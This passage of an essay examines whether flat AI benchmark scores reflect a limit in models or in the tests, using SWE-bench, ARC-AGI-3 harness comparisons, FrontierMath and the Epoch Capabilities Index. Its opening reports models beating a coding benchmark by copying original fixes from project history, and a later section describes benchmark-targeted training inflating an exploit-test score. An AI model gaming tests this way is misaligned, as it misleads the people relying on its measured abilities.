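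The top score of 80.3% is therefore close to, and possibly above, the highest score an honest solver could expect. Models can exceed that limit by guessing what a test requires, or by remembering or finding the original repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for new ones that experienced software developers write specifically for testing models.

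## Whether saturated benchmarks show a performance ceiling

The best model on MATH-500 scores 99.2%, so no later model can gain even one more point. It is tempting to conclude from flat scores like this that language models have reached a performance ceiling, a limit on what the models themselves can do. The argument has three steps:

1. The best scores on well-known benchmarks have stopped rising.
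2. If models were still improving, those scores would still be rising.
3. So models have stopped improving.

Flat scores on a saturated benchmark are hardly evidence that models have stopped improving, because the scores would look about equally flat if models were still improving. On MATH-500, a model that made half as many mistakes as the leader would get only two more questions right, and chance can easily produce that difference. Flat scores are no evidence that models are still improving either.

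### What each kind of ceiling predicts

A limit in the models and a limit in the test lead to different results elsewhere.

| | If the models have reached a limit | If only the test has |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tests of the same skill | Scores stall there too | Scores rise from one model to the next |
| Level at which scores flatten | Often well below the highest attainable score | Close to the highest attainable score |
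| New training methods, tools or test settings | Make little difference | Raise scores on harder tests |
| Passing time | The stall lasts through many releases by several developers | A harder test shows differences again |

A stall can also end when developers change how they train models. In that case, the stall reflected a limit of the old training method, not of language models in general.

Harder tests have a weakness as evidence because their designers pick tasks that current models fail, so scores start near the bottom and can hardly fall. But if models had reached their limit, scores would stay near the bottom. The useful evidence is how far scores rise while the test and its settings stay the same.

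### Scores on harder tests

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs puzzles to be easier for people than for AI, has released three versions of its test. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the first two measured passive reasoning, while the third, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model into unfamiliar games. The model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a baseline from about 500 members of the public.

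A harness is the program that shows the model each state of the game and passes the model's moves to the game. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses, so the table lists the harness along with the score.

| Test | Model | Score | Problem set or harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.4% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 7.8% | Standard harness |
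| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best model in July 2025 | about 5% | Original 50 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Best model in June 2026 | 88% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 98% | Corrected set of 43 problems |
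| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 74.2% | With tools |

In the same month, Claude Opus 5 scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-1 and far below it on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who looked only at ARC-AGI-1 would have seen no room for progress. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's games, using the standard harness, rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than five months. Models had therefore not reached a limit on such games in the spring of 2026.

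ARC Prize reported Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% together, so the higher score is not a later gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than people. But it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

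For FrontierMath, the 5% comes from the Chinese outlet QbitAI and the 98% from OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The 5% is not comparable with the other two scores, because more than a third of the original problems contained errors. The other two correspond to 38 and 42 solved problems out of 43. Tier 4 was meant to be research-level, but these scores leave almost no room to measure further progress on it.

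Open problems can still show progress, since nobody knows their answers in advance. The commentator thezvi reports that in November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person took part in the work, but if the report is right, models were still gaining mathematical ability that no Tier 4 score could have shown.

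Humanity's Last Exam is less informative about whether there is a ceiling. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) takes the 74.2% score, achieved with tools, from Anthropic's own table. Tools let a model look things up and calculate, so comparing this score with an earlier one without tools would mix the effect of the tools with any improvement in the model. The review of the exam's physics questions also found errors in the answer key, so it is unclear how far scores could rise above 74%.

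Some newer tests leave more room for scores to rise. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming test, compared with 56.3% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 27.6%. Developers choose which results to publish, but gains of this size show that at least these skills had not levelled off by November.

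### A stall at a low score

ARC-AGI-3 also shows that low scores can be hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, the best models scored close to zero on games that people could solve. Those scores looked much more like a limit in the models than a score of 99% does.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI's staff because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the benchmark game again at each move, with only a record of its moves and some brief notes to help. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

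OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarizes a long conversation so the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter also keeps the reasoning and uses compaction.

| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
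| GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The rows use different games, so the table can't show exactly how much better Astra is. Within each row, however, only the harness changes, and it accounts for 25 and 36 points. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so Sol was much closer to people than its official score suggested. (People can solve every game and still score well below 100%, because extra actions cost points.)

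Astra's results with different amounts of reasoning contain a false ceiling of their own.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the gains shrink from 16 points to 4.5 and then 3.4. Extending that curve would put Astra's limit in the sixties, but the same model scores at least 96.7% with the other harness, even with reasoning effort set to none. The curve flattened because the model was limited in what it could carry over from one move to the next, and more thinking at each move could only partly make up for that.

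Strands Agents claims a similar effect for an older model. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.2%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's measurements because Strands Agents is advertising its own product. If the result is right, a model from July already had nearly all the ability that the test measures.

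ARC Prize still reports standard scores because a minimal interface treats all developers alike and because the organization believes a future general intelligence should succeed under these conditions. These scores are reasonable for comparing models but a poor measure of the most a model can do, which would be better tested with the best harness available.

The stall on ARC-AGI-3 thus had two causes. Changing the harness for the same model showed that the setup was holding scores down, and comparing different models in the same harness showed that the models were also getting better. Greater scale ended the earlier stall on Word in Context, and Akhtar and colleagues give models that reason or use tools as examples of changes that can revive a stagnated benchmark.

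If performance on a task stayed flat despite a better setup, new training methods and much more compute, that would be strong evidence of a limit in the models. Writing may be a candidate, since thezvi's newsletter still called AI "remarkably bad" at it in November 2026. Designing useful evaluations of AI may be another, as METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But neither has a long series of reliable scores, so nobody can tell whether models have stalled or are improving slowly.

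### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Individual benchmarks are informative only for a few years or less, which makes long trends hard to see. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines them into one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI with researchers from Google DeepMind. It gives each model one number for ability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how quickly scores rise with ability. In an article of the same name, Epoch AI explains that an S-shaped curve then relates these numbers to scores. If one ignores lucky guesses, the logistic version is

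score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty and k the steepness of the curve. The next table applies this to two invented tests with k = 0.2.

| Ability of the model | Easy test (D = 130) | Hard test (D = 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

The abilities, difficulties and slopes are not known in advance, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce all the published scores. Suppose the slopes are known and one model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Its ability must be 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 20 points apart. A later model that takes only the hard test and scores 88% must be 20 points more able than the first, even though the two models never both had middling scores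 on the same test.

The easy test barely separates models rated 150 and 160, so it has little influence on their ratings, but it still helps determine the difficulty of the hard test. The series can therefore continue after a benchmark saturates, as long as some models have taken both the old and new tests and someone keeps producing harder ones. If every test were saturated, the index, like the tests themselves, could not show how far the best models had advanced.

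The original paper combined results from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The index's units are arbitrary. Globaia, which republishes the data, says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. GPT-4's score, for example, was 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in another.

### How fast the index has risen

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looked for a change in the trend among models that set a new record on the index. The best fit was two straight lines that meet on 8 April 2024.

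| Period | Points per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |

The date of the speed-up is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. There were only 17 record-setting models, and the scores of the early ones are imprecise. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily it penalized the extra line. It did not test a smooth acceleration, which might fit just as well. So there is good but not overwhelming evidence that progress sped up, and much stronger evidence that it did not slow down in those years.

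Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability and linked the acceleration to models trained to reason. A later Epoch AI analysis found that the best models without such training gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while the record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Judging progress by GPT-4.5 alone would have missed o1, which came out two months earlier and scored five points higher. The slower trend may have reflected a limit of the training method, which developers got past by changing the method.

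The record kept rising in 2026, from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. No model in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September had beaten Fable 5, so the record had been flat for nearly three months. The trend line for early September was at 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra, released that week, a score of 167.

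We should expect pauses of that length. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model had changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically led for about seven weeks. A gain of 14 points a year is about 2 points in seven weeks, which is often less than the width of the 90% interval for a single model's score. Comparing two successive leaders is therefore weak evidence about whether progress has stopped.

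### What the index assumes

The most obvious simplification is that one number can describe a model's ability. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.2 with two rivals, as reported by Hindustan Times, shows where this breaks down:

| | FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | AutomationBench (business workflows) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.5% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.2% | 53.9% |

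Carbon ranks last at programming and first at business workflows, and no single ranking can match both results. An average can also keep rising when only a few skills improve, so the index can't rule out a ceiling in a particular skill.

The distances on the scale also depend on the formula, much as the size of an improvement in loss depends on how the loss is transformed. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a steady rise into an accelerating one, and compressing it would produce a slowdown. The steady trend is still a real finding, because the method uses no release dates or compute figures that could have produced it automatically. But any formula that keeps the models in the same order would also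 show new records in 2026, so it is more certain that models are still improving than how fast they are.

### Training for the tests

Both the successor tests and the index would mislead if developers improved models mainly on the kinds of task that tests contain. This has happened to some degree. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because models might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also built a version using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score fell to 39% on this version.

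The drop may be partly because the newer vulnerabilities were harder to exploit. Even so, Astra clearly hadn't mastered the skill, despite its perfect score on the old test. The saturated test made Astra look better than it was, whereas an ordinary ceiling effect hides how good a model is.

The index offers limited protection against training for benchmarks. If a developer trains a model for one benchmark, that score will be an outlier among the model's results. But if all developers train on tasks like those in most benchmarks, scores will rise together, and the index will count the shared rise as ability. Epoch AI lists such optimization as a limitation of its approach, and *General capability* argues that the models partly shape which benchmarks exist. Test designers also prefer tasks that a program can mark, which also suit reinforcement learning. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games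 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### From tests to open-ended work

If benchmark gains reflect general ability, they should carry over to work that has no answer key. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) examined this in two case studies. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished conference work and did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had much the same outcome.

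Opus 4.8 scores more than 30 points above GPT-4 on the index, so there is a sharp contrast between its score and the usefulness of its research. However, the sample is very small, and without the same experiment on earlier models, the result shows a weakness but doesn't show that progress has stalled. Earlier models might have failed at the engineering as well as the research, in which case the rejected papers would still represent progress.

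In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, from September 2026, Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat while benchmark scores were climbing. OpenAI later estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, which doesn't fit that interpretation well. The two sets of figures may cover different tasks, and people at OpenAI may have started giving agents more suitable work. The later figures make a complete stall unlikely, but they don't show that performance on research tasks improved as fast as benchmark scores.

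Users' reports are similarly mixed. In *AI #197*, thezvi judges that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that a user's own tasks can saturate as a benchmark does.

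### Could a ceiling still come?

Continued gains up to late 2026 refute the claim that models had already stopped improving on the skills these tests cover, but they don't show that the gains will continue. An S-shaped curve can look straight for most of its rise, as in the invented reinforcement learning example. Epoch AI's straight lines describe past gains and give no information about what would change the trend.

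The gains have also depended on training compute growing fivefold a year. If that growth slowed, the index might slow too, even though nothing limited the models themselves. Researchers would therefore have to analyze a future plateau in the same way as the one on ARC-AGI-3, by checking whether compute had kept growing, and training methods and test settings had kept improving, while scores stood still.

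Epoch AI's projection gives a rough idea of how long a record would have to stand to be unusual. The lower edge of its 90% interval reaches 166.2 at the start of 2027 and rises by about a quarter of a point per week. If the record had stayed at Astra's 167, it would fall below the interval in late January 2027, nearly five months after Astra's release. Even a pause that long would be evidence of a ceiling only if the index still included enough correctly marked tests on which the best models scored well below the maximum.
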